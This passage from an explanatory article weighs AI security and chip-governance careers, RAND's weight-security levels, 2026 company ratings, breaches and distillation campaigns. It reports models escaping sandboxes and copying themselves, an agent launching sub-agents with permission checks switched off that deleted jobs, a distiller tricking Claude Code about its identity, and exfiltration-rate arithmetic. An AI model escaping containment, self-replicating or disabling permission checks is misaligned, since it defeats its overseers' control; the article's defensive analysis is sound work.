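The A800 did arithmetic as fast as the A100. Nvidia later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2023 Nvidia had shipped about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, which together had as much raw computing power as 155,000 H100s. The US government moved to stop these sales in October 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the H100's raw computing power, which suggests that a slower interconnect was no longer enough to satisfy the rules. The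 government restricted the H20 too in April 2025, then partly loosened its controls later that year.

Someone who knew how Nvidia builds its chips might have predicted the A800. But the officials who wrote the rule must have had some technical advice, since few generalists would have thought of interconnect speed. They may have known about the gap and accepted it to leave some trade open. A generalist might also have found the problem by asking a chip engineer to read the draft. If so, governments need a few engineers they can consult more than they need many full-time specialists. 80,000 Hours itself expects deep hardware knowledge to add less in grantmaking and in policy work that is not mainly about chips.

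## The case against giving these careers priority

Even if both careers do some good, people worried about AI risk may have better uses for their time. Some people who make this argument work in security, and several who recommend the careers accept that the objections have some merit.

### Keeping out a determined state

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, half-jokingly uses the term "security doomers" for people who think nobody can protect AI systems from the best state hackers, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He sets out their case in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* before disagreeing with it. An attacker has many possible ways in and needs only one to work. Iran took great trouble to protect its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, but Israel and the United States still sabotaged it with Stuxnet, a computer worm that reportedly cost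 around a billion dollars.

Brundage thinks the main drawback of strong security for an AI company is that it slows the company down. If fewer employees can access the weights, fewer can help improve the model. He thought no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so none could accept measures that slowed its research by half. American companies also couldn't require a security clearance for everyone, because they depend on many foreign researchers.

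Brundage's answer is to give up on protecting most algorithmic insights, which a researcher can remember and pass on in a sentence or two, and concentrate on the weights of the most important models. A trillion-parameter model takes up a few terabytes, and almost nobody, even inside the company, needs direct access to the file. A data centre could let requests and answers through, restrict all other traffic, and require several people to approve any transfer of the weights. If a thief could then smuggle out only 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a two-terabyte file would take 200 days.

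Brundage compares weights to the private keys that make online commerce secure. Owners routinely keep these keys safe, though some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. But a large model's weights are much bigger than a key and have to be spread across many chips that use them constantly. Brundage acknowledges that confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is working on it, can't yet handle models of the size companies sell. He argues that strong protection for weights may be possible and that companies and governments should share the cost of finding out.

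Security doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, as Karnofsky argued when he stressed delay. Suppose a state makes one serious attempt to steal a model every four months, and each has a 50% chance of success. The chance that it gets the weights within a year is

1 − 0.5^3 ≈ 0.88

If better security cuts the chance of each attempt succeeding to 20%, the figure falls to

1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 0.49

and the average wait rises from 8 months to 20.

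Governments or companies could settle much of this dispute by building a prototype of Brundage's data centre and paying skilled hackers to attack it for months. They would learn less about bribery and blackmail, and would still have to guess how hard a state would try. Whether strong security will be ready in time is also a matter of forecasting. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish estimated that the research needed for the highest level of security would take perhaps five years. If dangerous AI arrives sooner, only partial protection will be ready.

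### Containing a superintelligence

Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving surveyed the field in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* and concluded that more people should work in it. She also listed counterarguments, which she called reasonable. One is that a superintelligent AI could evade any defence, so people should work only on alignment, which means giving AI the goals its developers intend.

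Chaver argues that security matters most if researchers fail to solve alignment before AI becomes dangerous. Developers will then have models they can't trust but will probably want to use anyway. Many of those models may be far from superintelligent. A defence that holds against them for two years could give researchers two years of useful work, including work on alignment. She adds that security techniques depend less on how an AI is built than, say, methods for interpreting a model's inner workings, so they are more likely to remain useful if the technology changes.

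The time security could gain depends on how quickly AI goes from dangerous to impossible to contain. If that transition takes a few weeks, the objection is nearly right. Tests on existing models can show whether today's defences work, but not how long the transition will take. The objection also barely applies to human thieves, who might steal a model well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

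### Whether the danger is exaggerated

A June 2025 episode of CSIS's AI Policy Podcast, *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf*, included a segment on "AI security doomerism". Rohlf, a security engineer at Meta, was one of the experts RAND consulted for its study of model weights, though not all of them agreed with all its conclusions. In his writing, he calls people who expect AI to bring disaster "doomers", and he thinks they neglect basic facts about computers and money.

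Rohlf (2024) concluded in *AI Replication* that no existing model had the abilities needed to copy itself across the internet, and that such replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. An AI would have to find chips, memory and storage for its copies. Odd jobs online might pay for those, but probably not for training a successor. Ransomware would pay better, with an average payment of about $5 million in 2024, but would attract the police. The AI could also break into other people's machines, but it would have to find flaws in systems it couldn't inspect, which is hard enough that human hackers often trick employees instead.

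Rohlf's reassurance about what models could do is out of date. Since he gave it, some of OpenAI's models have escaped their sandbox, and Palisade Research has found that models can copy themselves to other machines without human help, according to Landymore in *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Rohlf did consider escape from a sandbox the more realistic near-term worry, because a model can study the software that confines it.

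His other main argument has lasted better. In *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma*, also from 2024, Rohlf argued that AI should help defenders more than attackers. Defending already takes more resources than attacking, so defenders have more to gain from automation. CSET's *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, which he wrote in 2025, explains that programmers can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers can reach them.

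In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe credits Rohlf with convincing him of this. In July 2026 Saxe added that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more chips and control the software under attack. He also said that AI that can help deceive people had been widely available for several years without transforming crime. Early results with Mythos gave the argument some support. Mozilla used the model to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, 2026).

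Others think Mythos changed the balance. Scholars had warned against exaggerating the power of hackers, arguing that attackers succeed mainly because defenders are badly organised and that hacking rarely decides political conflicts. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, accepted that these warnings had been right but said they no longer applied. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within 6 to 18 months, which would leave too little time for defenders to catch up. In June 2026 an alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI capable of overwhelming government and business defences was months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). But three months later, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that some experts still thought established security measures could largely control the risk.

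Evidence can settle this argument, and some should arrive soon. If the sceptics are right, successful attacks should not become much more frequent or destructive as hackers adopt AI. Mozilla's result shows how well AI can find flaws, but not how quickly hospitals and water companies will install the fixes.

Arguments about ordinary hacking don't address much of the case for guarding AI models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* distinguishes criminals who use AI to hack people, which might cost billions of dollars but which society would survive, from an AI that seizes control. A person could agree with Rohlf about hacking and still worry about an AI seizing control. Saxe also says that a skilled, well-funded team can already get into any organisation it likes. He means that AI adds little to such a team's powers, but if he is right, frontier models are easy to steal. Saxe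 also argues for relaxing restrictions because open-weight models are only a few months behind, which is a separate objection.

Thieves may have weaker motives than people assume, which is a more direct reason to doubt the danger of theft. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, points out that stealing an American frontier model would damage a state's diplomatic relations if the theft became known. AI companies would also tighten their security, so the thief might get only one chance, though Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if it got many. These are reasons for a state to wait for a model worth the trouble, and they weaken as models become more valuable.

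### Fewer people in control

Chaver also mentions that better security might concentrate power. If one company or government has by far the strongest AI, good security helps it stay ahead. Restricting access to the weights may also mean that fewer employees know enough to object if their leaders misuse the model.

Secrecy can also lead to bad decisions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) blames it for some Cold War panics, such as American fears of a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap", which encouraged the arms race because few people could check the facts. The paper proposes that the United States develop advanced AI in partnership with companies and allied governments. That would at least let more than one government see the work.

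*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a more extreme case, in which the US government takes direct control of the most advanced AI development. It proposes seven safety features and warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than leaving the work to companies. Brundage's rule that several parties must approve any transfer of the weights could also help, since it would constrain a chief executive as well as a spy. Protection against hidden loyalties could help too, if it applied to a company's own leaders. But all these safeguards depend on powerful people accepting limits on themselves, and security staff who work for those people may not be able to insist on such limits.

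The disagreement is partly about values. Some people would rather see several rivals with powerful AI than one careful developer that nobody can challenge. Others think each additional owner makes a catastrophe more likely. Researchers could test whether multi-party approval works under pressure, but that wouldn't settle whether people should fear concentrated power more than the spread of powerful AI.

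### Giving a rival a reason to attack

A government that expects to steal its rival's best model can wait, but if theft becomes impossible, it may conclude that sabotage is the only way to avoid falling permanently behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that secrecy and an advantage that might be irreversible together create a "digital first-strike" incentive. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that extreme security would probably require concentrating a project in very few places, where a single military attack could do more damage.

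A simple calculation shows how security could tip the decision:

expected loss from waiting = (chance the rival succeeds) × (chance of failing to copy its AI) × (loss from falling behind)

Suppose a government thinks its rival has a 50% chance of success, and puts its own loss at 100 if it falls behind and 30 if it attacks. If the government's spies have an 80% chance of copying the AI, the expected loss from waiting is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10, which is less than 30, so it waits. If the rival's security cuts the spies' chance to 10%, the expected loss from waiting rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45, and attacking looks better. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the attack would work.

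Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses one version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Each state would avoid a dash for dominance because it knew others could respond, first with cyberattacks and, in the extreme, by destroying data centres. This is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it, and very strong security could prevent both.

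One safeguard is to protect the weights without hiding the whole project. Inspections like those Shavit proposed could show a rival how a country was using its chips without revealing the model. These inspections would need both security and chip specialists. Rohlf foresaw a similar danger from better cyber defences in general, since states that lose an easy way to spy may feel threatened. He did not suggest weakening the defences, but wanted governments to cooperate and perhaps agree on new norms.

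Nobody can test in advance whether a government would attack another country's data centres. The attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz shows that states sometimes sabotage technology they fear, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A government considering an attack on American or Chinese data centres would face a much greater risk of retaliation, and that risk might matter more than anything a security engineer does.

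### Harm from chip work

80,000 Hours warns that governments or others could abuse tools for monitoring chips. A scheme to find dangerous training runs also collects information about how companies use their computers, and a government might extend it to monitor political opponents or ordinary customers. 80,000 Hours suggests that specialists work on ways to monitor chips while protecting privacy. Engineers can test whether a system such as Shavit's leaks secrets, but that won't show whether a future government will respect its limits, or settle how much intrusion is acceptable, which is a question of values.

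Someone who joins a chipmaker to gain experience may also speed up AI by improving the company's chips. If Nvidia could have hired someone almost as good, the effect on the pace of progress is small. An engineer with rare skills might speed it up noticeably, and such engineers could also do the most good in governance. Some people may also find a high salary hard to leave. 80,000 Hours advises those who expect this to save more than usual or donate whatever they earn above a set amount.

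Export controls could worsen relations between states or concentrate power in the countries that keep their access to chips. Restricting access to models can have a similar effect. An article in Just Security on the limited release of Mythos warned of tensions when only a select few can use a vastly superior model. 80,000 Hours advises thinking through a plan's consequences with experts in strategy and policy, which is sensible but a weak safeguard. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* goes further by proposing international institutions modelled on the nuclear inspectorate and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Rivals might resent negotiated limits less than those imposed by one side. Past controls offer some evidence, but nobody can observe how the same governments would have got on without them.

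### Other fields that may need people more

Chaver's case for security relies mostly on how few people work on it, and she concedes that some other parts of AI safety are even smaller and may matter as much or more. She replies that security problems are well defined and that experts have already developed many of the techniques, so people can make concrete progress.

Under the formula 80,000 Hours uses, an extra person can do more good in a larger field if its problem is easier to make progress on. Suppose 50 people work on a security problem, and doubling their number would solve 10% of it. One more person adds 2% to the effort and solves roughly 0.2% of the problem. In a more speculative field with ten people, one more adds 10% to the effort, but if doubling it would solve only 1% of the problem, that person solves roughly 0.1%. The extra person therefore does more good in security if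 the two problems are equally important, but less if the speculative one is three times as important. Surveys can measure how many people work in each field. Estimates of how solvable and how important each problem is are mostly judgement, and could change if AI takes over some of the work.

Security also includes fields of very different sizes. Chaver estimated that 150 to 200 people were helping to protect critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks, while only 5 to 10 were contributing to an area that included incident reporting systems. She does not recommend protecting infrastructure or testing how well models can hack as top priorities, because both already have a fair amount of money and talent. Someone who hears only that AI safety needs security experts could easily end up in one of these two fields.

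## How well model weights are protected today

How secure model weights are depends on who is trying to steal them, since a system that keeps out amateur hackers may barely slow down an intelligence agency. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed what has become the usual way to measure this, a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to defeat a stronger class of attacker. By December 2026, the two companies with reported ratings, OpenAI and Anthropic, were near the middle of the scale. They could probably stop most criminals, but not the better state hackers.

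### How RAND built its scale

Nevo and five colleagues interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in security, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at such organisations. The others were six government national security specialists, six prominent figures from the security industry and two insider-threat experts. RAND also searched public records for real attacks, but those records are incomplete. Many of the national security experts said most of the attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

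The scale starts with five classes of attack, based on the resources behind an operation. The first and weakest covers amateurs, including people who attack machines at random. The second covers professional hackers who put moderate effort into targets that look easy. RAND groups famous criminal gangs, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees in the third class because a robust defence against any of them costs about the same. The fourth covers the standard operations of the leading state-backed groups, which can mount more than 100 a year. The fifth contains only the few operations that the most capable states prioritise.

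Those states have extensive resources for cyberattacks. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and in 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Once a state has built its tools, it can attack another target fairly cheaply, so the full cost of developing an attack is a poor predictor of whether a state would use it.

RAND then listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Four cover ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing login details, undermining the system that checks those details, and bypassing the main defences, perhaps through a forgotten copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation. The remaining four are physical access to machines, attacks through suppliers, unusual ways of reaching data (such as eavesdropping), and recruiting, blackmailing or planting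 staff. RAND included a method if it found a real case, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most of those who commented thought the method likely to emerge.

The experts rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score reflects the chance that a single operation could use the method successfully against an average technology company with only basic protection. Success meant getting closer to the weights, even without obtaining them. RAND used the scores to decide which defences belonged at which level. For example, if a method scored 1 for the three weaker classes and 3 for the fourth, a defence against it would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 methods fit this pattern, being infeasible for criminals but feasible for states. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against these methods.

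The scores are approximate. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, and RAND used what it called a "center of mass" of their opinions. RAND warned that the scores might understate the danger, because capable attackers probably know methods that nobody else has discovered. It mostly assumed that the thief was a foreign state acting in secret, and a company would be much harder to protect if its own government were willing to raid its offices.

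### What each level requires

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also has everything in SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Main additions | Security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Standard security products, multifactor authentication, a log of who opens the weights | May be one person |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals | Weights kept only on servers, stronger encryption, hardware security keys, tests by outside hackers | Qualified staff on call at all hours |
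| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, restricted ways of using them, two independent layers of defence | At least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger, including one with experience of state-level hacking |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, limits built into hardware, four independent layers | About 100 people or more, at least ten of them with experience of state-level hacking |
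| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation or new secure hardware, armed guards, eight independent layers | As for SL4, with a continuing search for crucial flaws such as zero-days |

At SL2, a company mainly has to apply well-known security measures thoroughly. It must install security updates on staff computers within a week, train everyone to recognise attempts to trick them and make sure no part of the network has been forgotten. SL2 isn't designed to stop a dishonest employee, although RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

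SL3 protects the weights mainly by preventing staff from reading them directly. RAND gives three ways for staff to keep working with the model. They can use a few approved functions, such as sending the model text and getting text back. They can run any code they like on a machine that lets very little data out. Or they can work freely on computers with no outside connections, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND would allow 100 people to use the second method and 50 the third, and only 20 could copy the weights. These limits make Nevo's calculation about 50 employees with full access less alarming, because a single disloyal employee can no longer simply copy the file.

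Each "independent layer" in the table is a set of defences that should hold even if all the others fail. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any fails, the company counts its whole system as failed. RAND wants more layers at the higher levels because it expects states to have many zero-days, each of which might defeat a layer without warning.

At SL4 a company no longer relies on software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The weights sit in a physically separate system, and requests reach them through simple, specialised hardware that can't run other programs. The company bans phones nearby, vets its investors and gives the security team a veto over products that would weaken protection. To test the protected system, it also runs a program inside it that constantly tries to copy itself out. RAND suspected that cloud companies' standard services could not meet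 these requirements.

For a company with 5,000 employees, the 5% staffing rule already means 250 people, more than the 100 that SL4 requires. A large company moving from SL3 to SL4 may therefore need few extra people, but it needs people with different skills. At least ten must have real experience of state-level hacking, and the team should include both attackers and defenders. A significant number should be top experts who can find zero-days of worldwide importance. Someone who has just finished a network security course would not meet these requirements, but might well be useful to a company still working on SL2 or SL3.

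### Slowing the weights on their way out

Like Brundage's data centre, SL3 and SL4 limit how fast data can leave. This works because the weights are huge while the text a model produces is small:

time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes. If data can leave at 10 megabytes a second, stealing them takes about 2.3 days, so a thief who broke in on Friday evening could finish before work on Monday. If the limit is 100 kilobytes a second, the same theft takes about 231 days. The company has far longer to notice, and the model may be out of date by the time the thief finishes.

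The real margin is smaller because a thief could store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 and still have a model that performs decently. This shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes and the time needed to steal it to 58 days. RAND adds that perhaps a quarter of a model might be enough to provide dangerous abilities, which would cut the time to about two weeks. It therefore advises companies to set their limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

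At SL3, the limit applies only to researchers who run their own code on the weights. RAND suggests allowing each of them a gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need more than 160 years to remove 2 terabytes, and 50 working together would need more than three years.

SL4 extends the limit to every connection between the protected system and the outside world, including those that serve customers. RAND gives the example of a total limit of 5% of the weights' size per year. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3 kilobytes a second. A token is about four characters of English, so this allows roughly 800 tokens a second, enough for 16 people who each receive 50. A popular chatbot has to serve far more people at once. The company could keep copies in many separate systems, each with its own limit, but a thief who got into several could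 take a different part of the model from each.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would hardly interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they would severely harm that work and wouldn't stop thieves either. Based on the arithmetic, both groups could be right about different systems. A strict limit would disrupt little work on a model that only a few hundred researchers use, but a great deal on one that serves the public. RAND said that setting the SL4 limit properly would need more research.

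### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They differed over details of SL3, which some wanted slightly stricter or looser. They disagreed much more deeply about the two highest levels. Some thought the measures in SL3 were enough to stop any attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

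If the optimists are right, a company that truly reached SL3 would have little left to do, while the work of getting from SL4 to SL5 is mostly wasted if the pessimists are right. RAND's benchmarks are a compromise between such views, and RAND described them as a rough guide, not a standard that companies could certify themselves against. An SL4 rating therefore means that a company has taken the precautions that experts on average thought necessary, but nobody has shown that those precautions work against a spy agency.

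Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company cut that number to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or impractical. Restricting how people can use the weights would ease this conflict, since a researcher who can't copy the file is much less dangerous. Even where experts agreed about which security measures to include, they differed about which did the most good.

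They did agree that insiders were a serious danger. They also overwhelmingly agreed that a company needs modern, well-run basic systems before anything more advanced will help, and that confidential computing was the best next step.

### Why SL5 was out of reach

In 2024 RAND said that no company could achieve SL5. It believed that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND recommends disconnecting the systems used for training and for much research, but a company can't disconnect the systems that customers use to access a model.

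Banks and internet companies already keep their most important secret keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant boxes that use a key without revealing it. RAND proposed a similar device for AI that would hold a model's weights, answer requests and carry out limited further training, but have no way of outputting the weights. No individual, however senior, could then take them. RAND knew of no working example in 2024. Engineers would have to link many such devices with connections fast enough to run a large model, and prevent thieves from working out the weights from the model's answers.

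Other technology needed to protect weights was also immature. Confidential computing on AI chips was not ready for commercial use, and existing versions did not protect against somebody with physical access to the chip. Companies could not properly audit the hardware of AI chips and network cards. Popular machine learning software relied on so much outside code that it would probably have failed a strict security review. RAND avoided measures that needed new scientific research, so these are mainly engineering problems. It still thought some would take years, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to implement every measure.

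### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter for the ratings, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the paper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not verify the story.

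Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The complaint is reasonable because much of what separates SL2 from SL3 can't be seen from outside. An assessor would need to know how many copies of the weights exist, who can open them and what happens when somebody tries. Without that information, a rating could as easily be too high as too low. But the result is not surprising, since the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* also put frontier companies at roughly SL3.

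The dispute is only about whether Anthropic has reached SL3. The company does not claim it can stop the best state hackers. In August 2026 it published a 186-page report on the risks of its models, which a security blogger summarised in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and states that combine new zero-days from that goal, and added that no frontier developer could yet meet the higher standard. Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' defences, so its statement is much weaker evidence about Google than about Anthropic itself.

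Anthropic listed ten protections for its weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access, and a list of the only programs allowed to run. These resemble measures in RAND's SL3 and SL4. But the public version of the report redacts caveats on six of the ten and doesn't show which six, so an outsider can't tell, for example, whether the limit on outgoing data covers every copy of the weights.

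*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee, whose AI use Anthropic was not logging, gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the deletion. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this, but as of the report, its monitoring still did not cover all staff or all use of sensitive computers. Anthropic believes the agent made an honest mistake. A malicious agent, or a thief using the employee's account, would have tried not to break anything and so might have gone unnoticed.

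Outsiders have also gained unauthorized access to AI companies' systems. In April 2026 contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to access several models, including Mythos, which remained reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed that route the same day. The contractors never reached the weights. In September three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI using an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*.

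Someone who breaks into a company should still face several more barriers before they can steal its weights. But three people at a small firm have far fewer resources than a state, or even a large criminal gang. RAND scored attacks by whether they brought a thief closer to the weights, and a break-in of this kind might do that.

The public can't use some of the models that are at risk of theft. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model that was noticeably better than the company's public ones at many internal tasks. Keeping a model private prevents customers from misusing it, but a thief inside the network could still look for it.

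### What companies promise and what the law requires

The three leading American developers describe their security aims in different terms, which makes their promises hard to compare. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 for a model that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for one that substantially speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate that research. Google DeepMind has argued that such measures protect society only if other developers adopt them too.

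The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead divides dangerous abilities into "High" and "Critical". A High model requires controls such as layered defences, restricted access and independent audits. OpenAI had not yet written the security standard for Critical models, and promised to halt development of any such model until it had done so. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

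Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, a level on its own scale. They are meant to stop roughly the same attackers as RAND's SL3, except for the most sophisticated insiders. On paper, this is stricter than Google DeepMind's target of SL2 for a model that could help with biological weapons, because SL2 does not cover insiders. But these targets are minimums, and Google may well protect its models better than its framework recommends. Anthropic's promise also became weaker when the company dropped its pledge to hold back training.

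So none of the three had promised to keep the best state hackers away from the models it was already selling. Google DeepMind's SL4 target comes closest, but it applies only once AI can do the work of the company's own researchers. By then thieves would have an especially strong reason to steal the model, and SL4 takes years to build.

California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The law sets no minimum level of protection, and the highest fine is $1 million per violation. A company could comply while saying publicly, as Anthropic does, that it can't stop state hackers.

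The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure behind them. Companies can show that they comply by following its code of practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs the code must specify which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others it should expect. A regulator could argue that any frontier developer should expect state hackers, but the code does not require a particular RAND level. The code also exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights are already public, which is reasonable because attackers could use the public model instead.

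Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies' spending on security did not match their warnings about AI, and that governments should require them to do more. Such a rule would need to specify the security required. RAND's levels are an obvious candidate, but RAND did not intend them as a legal standard, and the experts who worked on them could not agree on what the top two should contain.

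### What holds protection back

The obstacles differ by security level. Almost everything in SL2 and SL3 is known technology that companies can buy or build. If a rich company falls short of SL3, the reason is probably unwillingness to accept the inconvenience more than lack of money. RAND points out that many existing ways of working with models would break SL3's rules because they need full access to the weights. These include popular software for interpretability, the branch of safety research that studies what happens inside a model. Staff could do such work in an isolated room, but it would be slower, and RAND considered this method costly and hard to expand.

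A security engineer can reduce how much protecting the weights slows research. If researchers could run most of their experiments through an interface that never revealed the weights, the company would gain protection without losing much speed. This work is a more promising way for one person to help than arguing for stricter rules, because the company's leaders would have less reason to refuse.

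At SL4, the supply of people with the right experience becomes a tighter constraint. The companies have started looking for them in intelligence agencies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that OpenAI had apparently recruited from the CIA. Former intelligence officers know how states bribe and blackmail people, which few commercial security staff have had to learn. Fewer of them will know how to secure a data centre full of AI chips, so they cannot replace specialist engineers.

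Companies also depend on others for much of what SL4 requires, because they rent computing power from several cloud providers and buy chips they didn't design. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company expects protection to become harder, partly because it keeps adding data centres from providers whose security varies. Anthropic also expects attackers' abilities to improve faster than its defences. And as it makes other ways of copying or misusing its models more difficult, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. A company's weights could therefore become easier for a state to steal even if its security improves every year.

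The main obstacle to SL5 is missing technology. The SL5 Task Force is working on standards and designs for AI data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. Much of this work has to come early, because it's hard to rebuild a finished data centre around new hardware, and the centres now under construction will hold frontier models for years.

Urgency can shorten some of these delays. In December 2026, after AI systems made discoveries that threatened widely used encryption, OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward to 2027 security updates they had planned for several years later, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. Engineers already had new encryption methods to switch to. But nobody has yet built the device that RAND wanted for SL5, so a company that waited for a similar threat before starting on it would have nothing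 ready to install.

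## Whether guarding weights matters when abilities spread in other ways

Even if a company protected its weights perfectly, its rivals would have other ways to catch up. They could train their own models on its model's answers, hire people who know its methods, or wait for somebody to publish a model that is nearly as good. Saxe relies on the last of these when he argues for fewer restrictions on AI. If all three work well, stopping the theft of weights achieves little, and people worried about AI risk have less reason to spend years learning how to prevent it.

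### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer writes many prompts that call for some ability, such as fixing faulty software, and sends them to the teacher. The developer then collects the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them, and trains the student to produce similar text. The student's answers on that kind of task become more like the teacher's, though its weights don't become the same. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts, then train the student to earn higher grades. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

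In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Most of the prompts would have looked harmless individually, but Anthropic noticed variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which gave its own model the intermediate steps to learn from. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

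Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of weights but do little to stop distillation. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), developers can distil DeepSeek's R1 model with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. At four characters a token, 4 billion tokens are about 16 gigabytes of text, less than 1% of the size of a 2-terabyte file of weights. This text leaves the company as ordinary answers to customers, so stopping distillation is a job for security staff who detect fraudulent accounts, not for those who isolate servers.

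### The advisory of September 2026

In a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused more Chinese companies of distillation, naming Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three that Anthropic had accused. The agencies said that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies got around regional restrictions through a grey market of resellers, and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

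The agencies advised American companies to look for accounts with usage out of proportion to their subscriptions, and to share what they find. They also suggested giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers that are less useful for training.

Their boldest claim was that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development, not a supplement to it. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, without estimating how much of any model's ability came from distillation. A few months earlier, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* had pointed out that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular company. The advisory added names and long lists of copied models but didn't show this either.

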